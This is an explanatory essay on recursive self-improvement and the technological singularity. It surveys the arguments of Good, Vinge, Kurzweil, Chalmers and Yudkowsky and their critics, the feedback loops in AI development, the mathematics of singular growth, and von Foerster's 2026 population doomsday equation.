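# Recursive self-improvement and the technological singularity: definitions, training cycles and extrapolation

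## What recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and singularity mean

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. The process may speed up, keep a steady pace or slow to a stop. If it speeds up a great deal, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in what AI can do. The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history. Some writers expect it to come from superhuman intelligence, others from very fast technical progress of any kind. In mathematics, "singularity" has a narrower meaning, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Part of the argument about AI is over how literally to take a curve that reaches such a point.

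For most of their history, these terms described machines that nobody had built. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that AI systems now help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. He adds that the leading AI companies increasingly talk about having one system design and build its successor.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence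 explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Philosophers still dispute whether an explosion would follow.

He also called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine sets a very high bar. An AI that writes excellent code but judges poorly which research is worth doing would not meet it, but it could already speed up AI research. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of present AI. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since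 ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

### What Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil meant by "singularity"

The word "singularity" came into the subject separately, and a little earlier. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without recording which of them chose the word or mentioning intelligent machines, a growth curve or a date.

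Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The routes he listed were computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

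Vinge's singularity is mainly a limit on prediction. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and Vinge expected the next change to be as radical as the one that separated people from other animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, as their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable sooner and sooner. He read von Neumann as thinking only of ordinary progress. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. He did not think the limit on prediction was absolute, since people could still make their best guesses by considering what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

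The inventor Ray Kurzweil focuses on the acceleration of technology in general. He argues that each advance, from the first living cells to the computer chip, supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that this pace doubles roughly every decade, based on charts that critics have disputed. He uses "the Singularity" to mean change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". This change includes both superhuman machine intelligence and the merger of people with machines.

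Company leaders have recently used "singularity" to describe the present. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world was now in the singularity, which he described as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. His use of the term is much closer to Kurzweil's than to Vinge's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute to study advanced AI, had complained about the muddle long before. In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). In their mild forms the three support one another. In their strong forms they clash. Suppose that someone extends the trend in computer chips smoothly to 2099, straight past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast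 conflicts with Vinge, because it treats the world after superhuman intelligence as predictable. It also conflicts with Good, because it leaves out any jump in speed once machines do the research. (Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, though Ulam had printed it in 1958.)

### The mechanism, the process, the event and the infinity

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a text that Yudkowsky published in 2001. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes Yudkowsky's concept as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not only its skill at some task. A chess program that gets stronger with practice does not qualify unless it also gets better at improving.

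Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considered this new because people have never managed it. They invented farming, science and computers, but could not use the gains to get larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software or obtain more hardware, so he expected its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history. He also distinguished this from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy run by software copies of scanned human brains and concluded that it might double in size within months. Hanson's model does not describe an intelligence explosion, because it contains no mind cleverer than the cleverest person alive.

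Yudkowsky used a nuclear pile to illustrate the possible outcomes, though he warned that he was not arguing from the analogy. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction dies away. He called the AI equivalent an "intelligence fizzle", in which every gain in ability needs so much more computing than the last that the improvements peter out. If the average is slightly above one, growth continues at a moderate pace. In the AI equivalent, "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over a larger share of the world's thinking and the economy speeds up smoothly. An intelligence explosion requires an average well above one and gains that arrive quickly. A single system would then improve itself repeatedly without waiting for new chip factories to be built.

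The first nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, also shows why the length of each generation matters. Each generation of neutrons was only 0.06 per cent larger than the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same growth per generation would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The corresponding delay in AI is the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build.

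RSI is the mechanism that might set off an intelligence explosion, which is a process. Some people expect that process to lead to the technological singularity, an event or end state. Zhang and colleagues describe the same sequence. The mathematical singularity, by contrast, is a feature of a model, a date at which the equation gives infinity.

A person can accept one of these and reject another, as Kurzweil did in a single essay. He was sure there would be a rupture in human history, but he wrote that there would be no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates would stay finite, even if extraordinarily large. He thought the change would look like a break only to people with present-day minds. Unlike Vinge, he also thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

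The meaning of RSI has widened. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, uses the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it. He includes AIs that build a separate successor as well as those that edit their own files, and he includes loops whose gains soon run out. In this sense, RSI began years ago on a small scale, with an AI that found better methods for training neural networks (2016) and another that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022), the operation that takes up most of an AI chip's time. In the stricter sense, it may not have begun, because Zhang and colleagues hold that no system in use has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether RSI is under way. The broad sense is more useful for following the industry, because AI's share of the work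 keeps changing.

### How a company makes a new model

The AI discussed here is mostly large language models, programs that use an enormous set of numbers, called weights, to produce text and computer code. Companies build each new model in stages, which overlap in practice.

The first step is research, in which staff work with AI systems to look for better designs, data and training methods. They test ideas on small models because full-size trials cost too much. Many gains on small models don't carry over to full size, so they have to judge which ones will.

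Pretraining comes next, and in many projects it is the largest single computation. Thousands of chips process a vast amount of text. The model predicts each next fragment, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

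In post-training, the company usually starts with examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program. A grader, often itself a program, scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of a current model's ability to complete long tasks comes from this stage.

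Staff then test the model to measure what it can do and to look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they may send it back for more post-training. The company then deploys the finished model, running it on its servers for customers and for its own researchers. The researchers are the users who matter for RSI, because the cycle becomes recursive when the new model starts work on its successor. This can happen before any customer uses the new model.

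Only some improvements need a training run, the long computation that sets a model's weights. A new network design normally requires pretraining from scratch, but a new skill may need only some extra post-training of existing weights. Many improvements don't change the weights at all. An engineer or an AI can write better instructions for the model (the prompt), give it a search engine or a way to run code, let it keep notes between tasks, or let it compute for longer before it answers. They can also improve the program around the model, for instance by having it split a large job among several copies and check their results. If they make the code that runs the model more efficient, the same chips can run more copies, which can do more research.

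Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by what they change: the prompt, the stored memory and skills, the weights, or the surrounding code. Researchers have built examples of all four, and only changing the weights requires training. An AI could therefore make many rounds of the other three kinds of change during a single training run. It is harder to say how much an AI could improve this way before its fixed weights became the limit.

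### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can also improve AI by improving the chips that models run on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, separates three feedback loops by what the AI improves and how long the improvement takes to feed back into AI development.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods while the number of chips stays fixed. The main delay is training a new leading model, which Forethought estimated in March 2025 takes about three months. Fine-tuning and other post-training changes take much less time. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research of chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. Better chips then train and run better AI, but factories first have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of chips, which takes many months. The chip-production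 loop also needs robots to mine materials and to build and operate factories, and a new factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. Chip designers rely more on specialist knowledge that passes from one person to another, and they have to test their ideas on physical hardware. Production would have to wait for much better robots. The earlier loops would keep running when the later ones start. If the software loop is strong enough alone, the result is a software intelligence explosion, potentially the most sudden kind. If it is too weak, an intelligence explosion could still happen later and more slowly with help from chip design, or from chip design and production together. AI might also shorten the delays in these loops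 by finding quicker ways to train models or build factories.

### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in equal times, though people often call any fast growth "exponential". Growth is super-exponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. It is singular if the doubling times shrink so quickly that the quantity reaches infinity by a finite date. All singular growth is therefore super-exponential, but super-exponential growth is not always singular. The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 2.

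| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential, not singular | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | infinite |
| 5 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | no value |

The exponential quantity doubles once a year. The super-exponential one squares itself every year, which means one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. It becomes enormous but is finite on every date. The singular quantity takes two years to double the first time, one year the next, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into four years, and the model defines no value from then on. In year 3 the singular quantity is still the lowest of the three, which shows that growth toward infinity can look modest until shortly before the end.

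Kurzweil's picture belongs in the middle column. He wrote of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This fits his view that growth stays finite. Ord complains that recent models of RSI tend to miss the middle case, because the equation in common use goes directly from exponential to singular growth as the feedback gets stronger. So measuring faster-than-exponential progress in AI would not yet be evidence for a singularity.

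Ord is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes in a real infinity. The modellers generally expect something outside the equation, such as a physical limit, to make the curve stop applying before it reaches infinity. They claim that the curve fits well for some period before then, during which capability might rise by a very large factor. The same applies to exponential curves, since many processes that grow exponentially at first later level off.

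Singular growth reaches infinity by a set date. Unlike the other kinds of growth, it requires generations to keep getting shorter, with no lower limit, as Ord shows. Suppose instead that each new AI takes exactly a year to build and has the square of the last one's capability. This is the middle column, where the doubling time keeps falling although the generation time never changes. However large the yearly gain, four years contain only four generations, so capability is still finite at the end.

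## Arguments from premises: Good, Chalmers and their critics

Good set out his argument in a few lines and left out the step that carries most of the weight. With the missing links filled in, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
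4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one still, and so on.
6. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good did not write down steps 4 and 5. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out step 4 in *The Singularity* (2010), and Ord points out that Good only implied the repetition in step 5.

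Steps 1 to 5 can all be true while step 6 is false. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, the next is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but even if the series never ends, no machine is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the human designers. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next at least as easy to obtain. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on this assumption, which he never stated.

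A post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, describes how machine intelligence could keep growing without levelling off or exploding. In chess, more computing power brings diminishing returns in skill. If designing machines is like that, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T it would have reached roughly T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds such returns very plausible for machine design but acknowledges that nobody can be sure.

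### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say where it fails. In his terms, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
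2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Few people would call it an explosion if superintelligence arrived forty years after the first human-level AI, but that would still confirm Chalmers's conclusion.

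Chalmers gives two main reasons for premise 1. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to be able to do it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

AI researchers surveyed in the following years expected it sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites two of these surveys in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90 per cent chance within 100, though answers varied somewhat with how the question was framed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the most-cited researchers, and the median respondent gave a 50 per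 cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. Both surveys predate today's large language models. These figures also concern only the date of human-level AI, and a researcher can expect it by 2050 and still think that each later gain will be harder than the last. Thorstad reports that only a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the idea of an intelligence explosion, citing surveys and discussions from 2011 to 2022.

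Premise 2 depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers thinks AI+ will follow if the method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the original brain. Machine learning, the method AI companies now use, does look extendible to Chalmers, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

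### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 supplies the step missing from Good's argument, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. Suppose the best machine that people can build is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, this machine is also at least 10 per cent better at design, so it can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor. After n generations, the machines are at least 1.1 to the power n times as intelligent as people, which is more than 100 times by the forty-ninth generation.

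Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one family of AI systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers's argument needs a scale for intelligence, and he concedes that the choice of scale can decide the outcome. If a series of machines scores 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale, each is ten times better than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress with no explosion. This is one source of the criticism that a singularity is a product of how someone draws the curve. Chalmers answers that the scale has to fit people's ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are too rough to pick out one scale.

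He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes an ability, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. It also assumes a link from that ability to others that people care about, such as doing science. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability rises with it, then science explodes too. Chalmers calls the strength of this link an open question.

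An opponent can attack Chalmers's argument in three places. There may be no ability that amplifies itself, because human intelligence is already near a ceiling, because people cannot build anything cleverer than themselves, or because returns diminish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. The ability that amplifies itself may also have little to do with the abilities that matter, or a defeater may intervene. He counts shortages of energy and money as defeaters, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but less informative. It could still be true that there would be superintelligence "absent defeaters" even if a lack of chips or electricity stopped AI progress for a century.

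Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational: people may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may decline to build successors. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a foreign power might then produce one first. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies game theory to this problem, analysing how one party should decide whether to start RSI when another faces the same choice.

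In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought was the most promising place to attack.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that growth could then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he thinks its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence.

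His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem rather than in the researcher. Even a small rise in difficulty each generation would compound into a large one over many generations.

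This objection to Good is serious but not decisive. In an intelligence explosion, research effort also rises, since each generation of AI adds more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad notes that many defenders of an explosion already build rising difficulty into their models, so the two sides differ mainly over the size of the effect.

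He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, the whole program can run at most ten times faster. Likewise, if a tenth of research consists of waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, AI can make research at most ten times faster, however quickly it does the rest. A tenfold speed-up would still be an enormous change. Hardware also has physical limits, since chips overheat and their parts are approaching the size of atoms.

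Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in the fifty years to 2022, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

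The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem because both games use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers's problem of scale therefore also applies to his critics. But Thorstad's challenge still stands. Anyone who says that AI grows exponentially more intelligent has to name the measure and show that a higher score on it makes a system a proportionately better designer of AI.

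Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. It is also unclear whether the difference was small, or whether Turing was more intelligent than every contemporary who failed to design a computer.

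Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the other leading philosophical defence. Bostrom models the rate of improvement in AI as the design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system. To get runaway growth, he supposes that improvement becomes easier as the system gets more capable, and he argues from the past that computer power kept doubling under roughly constant effort. But by the estimate that Thorstad cites, keeping chips on that trend took eighteen times as much research by 2014 as in 1971.

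All this shows that the case for sustained explosive growth is weak, but not that such growth won't happen. Thorstad's wording has moved towards this more limited claim, from calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 working paper to calling them "undersupported" in the published version.

### Chollet on environment and linear progress

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, doubts that one mind could improve itself in this way. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is part of a larger system of body, surroundings and culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and little to learn from. He wrote that civilisation as a whole will build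 superhuman AI, but that no single AI will be able to build a better one, just as no single person can.

He added that self-improving systems are already common. Better robots make better robots, money earns more money, and science produces tools for more science. None of these systems has exploded, in his view, because bottlenecks and opposing forces always appear. Science has used ever more people and computers, yet he thinks it has advanced at a roughly linear pace.

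In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) had tried to explain this with a toy model. The model has a fixed pool of possible discoveries, each of which has a random value and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same total effort available, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that this effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

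Chollet then imagined an AI that researches AI and uses each discovery to work faster. Each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the AI's total knowledge and speed level off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress dies away. With exponentially growing resources, the AI could make linear progress, which is how Chollet explains the record of science. The result follows almost entirely from the assumption that the pool of discoveries is limited and their value falls at a constant rate, as in the series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Chollet wrote that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available. He had no data on the size of the pool for AI.

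Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but saw no reason why it should need much. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, played Go against itself for three days and surpassed the knowledge of the game that people had built up over generations. This is a good counterexample to the general claim that no single system can overtake what a civilisation has learned. It is less helpful for AI research, because Go has fixed rules, takes very little computation to simulate and ends with a clear winner, while testing a new way to train a model takes substantial hardware and time.

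Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because the researchers would have to wait for their programs to run. This estimate is speculative, but it allows for bottlenecks and is still a very large speedup.

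His argument about returns to cognitive work comes from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a bigger one only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it needs. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for several million years. In its reply, MIRI takes this as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. If so, returns to intelligence rose during the evolution from ape to human. However, the evidence stops at the human level, and it concerns how useful a bigger brain is to an animal, not how hard it is to find the next improvement in AI.

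Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science has progressed linearly in recent history. He attributed this to human institutions and to human biology, which makes every newborn learn from the beginning, whereas an AI can copy what another AI knows. He rejected Chollet's stronger claim that systems with such feedback cannot grow exponentially in practice, because the world economy has done so. The economy is a fair counterexample to that claim, but it is not an example of an explosion, because it grows by only a few per cent a year.

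El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that sixty years after Good, nobody had observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement. But Good's claim was about what happens once a machine can outdo people at designing machines, so both sides expect no explosion before then.

### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In November 2026, Eryk Salvaggio asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" is. The question has some merit, because no single part of the present loop improves itself. The loop runs through whole companies, where staff choose research questions, models write code, and data centres run the experiments.

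Salvaggio worries partly that groups of AI agents lack variety. The agents are usually copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they did not change course when an approach was plainly failing. Salvaggio connects this with the way companies train models, by rewarding answers that a program can check. In Chalmers's terms, programming ability might amplify itself without improving research judgement. The experiment shows such a gap in 2026, but it is little evidence of how long the gap will last.

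The missing "self" is a weaker objection to the argument itself. Good, Chalmers and Conitzer all describe one system that creates another, and Ord's definition of RSI includes people in the loop. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether the improving system is one agent or a hundred, if it behaves coherently as seen from outside. The argument requires better systems to lead to better systems, and this can happen within a company.

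Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the "self" in self-improvement, starting from John von Neumann's work on machines that copy themselves. Von Neumann thought that a machine below some critical complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. His self-copying machine had two parts, a working machine and a tape describing it. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues argue that sustained self-improvement without outside help probably requires an AI that can consult and simulate an adequate description of itself. They find no evidence that current language models can do this fully.

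The requirement applies to whatever unit is improving, which could be a company rather than a model. A company keeps the weights, code and training records on its servers, where an AI working on the next model can read them. The company might therefore meet the requirement even if the model doesn't meet it alone. The choice of unit also affects the pace of improvement. As long as people choose the questions and approve the results, part of the loop runs at human speed, which is one of the bottlenecks Thorstad has in mind.

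### From possibility to speed

Thorstad allows that rising difficulty may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Several defenders now argue for a more limited claim of this kind. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that a fast change large enough to matter for safety is credible. Both keep Good's mechanism but drop his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

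Arguments from premises can show that an explosion is possible in principle and which assumption about returns it depends on, but not how large those returns are or how long each generation takes. Conitzer thinks the field still lacks even a clear framework for considering the likely outcomes.

Chalmers treated intelligence and speed separately for this reason, but he also described how they might combine. Suppose AI designs its own processors and doubles their speed every two years of its own working time. In calendar time, speed then follows the singular curve in the earlier table and becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling also makes the AI 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers did not expect physics to allow this, though he thought both might go far beyond the human level before reaching a limit.

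Without the assumption about speed, the proportionality thesis is compatible with almost any timetable. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain takes forty-nine generations, which is less than a year if each takes a week and about half a century if each takes a year.

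## Curves fitted to history and the singularity dates they gave

Several researchers have looked for an approaching singularity in historical records instead of arguing from premises. They fit a curve to a quantity with a long history, such as world population or economic output, and extend it into the future. Some of these curves reach infinity on a definite date, and the best known of those dates passed in November 2026.

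### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. The paper gives the date a margin of five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

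The curve is almost a simple hyperbola. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger human population would grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate and so would get better at feeding and protecting themselves as their numbers rose. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left before the date when the curve reaches infinity. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling should have taken about 33 years and the one after it about 17.

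| Date | Formula | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Start of 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Start of 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Start of 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that this was still true in 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. After that, the gap between the formula and the actual population grew very quickly.

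The actual growth rate diverged from the formula about twenty years before the total population did. World population was growing by roughly 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s, and the rate has fallen ever since, to below 1 per cent. Under the formula, it would have kept rising, to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. Anyone who plotted the growth rate in the 1970s could have seen that the formula would fail, even though the total still appeared to fit.

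Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility he thinks von Foerster did not allow for. The equation does leave it out, but von Foerster's paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never expected a real doomsday and wanted to show that some limit would have to take hold. The best-remembered line of von Foerster's paper, that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death", fits that reading.

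### A date built into the curve

The date 2026.87 is one of three numbers in the formula that the fitting method adjusts to match the data. The method returns a value for it whatever the data are. An exponential curve has no such number, so fitting one to the same population figures can never produce a doomsday date. In this sense, the singularity comes from the choice of curve, and the data only help to set its date.

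A hyperbola fitted to steady doubling will give a singularity date, even though steady doubling never reaches infinity in a finite time. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a simple hyperbola through its values in 2000 and 2010 reaches infinity in 2020. A hyperbola through its values in 2010 and 2020 reaches infinity in 2030. The predicted singularity is always ten years after the later data point. The same thing can happen with curves fitted to AI test scores.

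A predicted date that stays the same as new data come in is therefore better evidence than a date alone. Von Foerster and his colleagues offered something like this test. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they put their own accuracy at about ten years. As a share of the time left before doomsday, the errors shrink much less, from up to a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to up to about a seventh for Napoleon and von Foerster's group.

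The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the fit with modern data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line sloping down to zero. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, only a few years from the date given in 1960. A hyperbola described population growth well over those two centuries, and a plain exponential did not.

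The singularity date is much less stable over longer periods. Yakovenko found that one hyperbola cannot describe the whole of history. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE and then somewhat faster. A curve fitted to the figures up to 1700 also reaches infinity, but not until 3130. Around 1700 growth abruptly became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Even with figures up to 2000, Johansen and Sornette had earlier found acceptable fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050 by slightly changing how sharply the curve bends.

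Yakovenko's own forecast has the same weakness. To remove the infinity, he replaced the hyperbola with a curve that rises alongside it, peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, a net loss of about 75 million people a year. The new curve is symmetrical around the date when the hyperbola became infinite, so it must peak then and fall as fast as it rose. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths by age group, expects the population to keep growing to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

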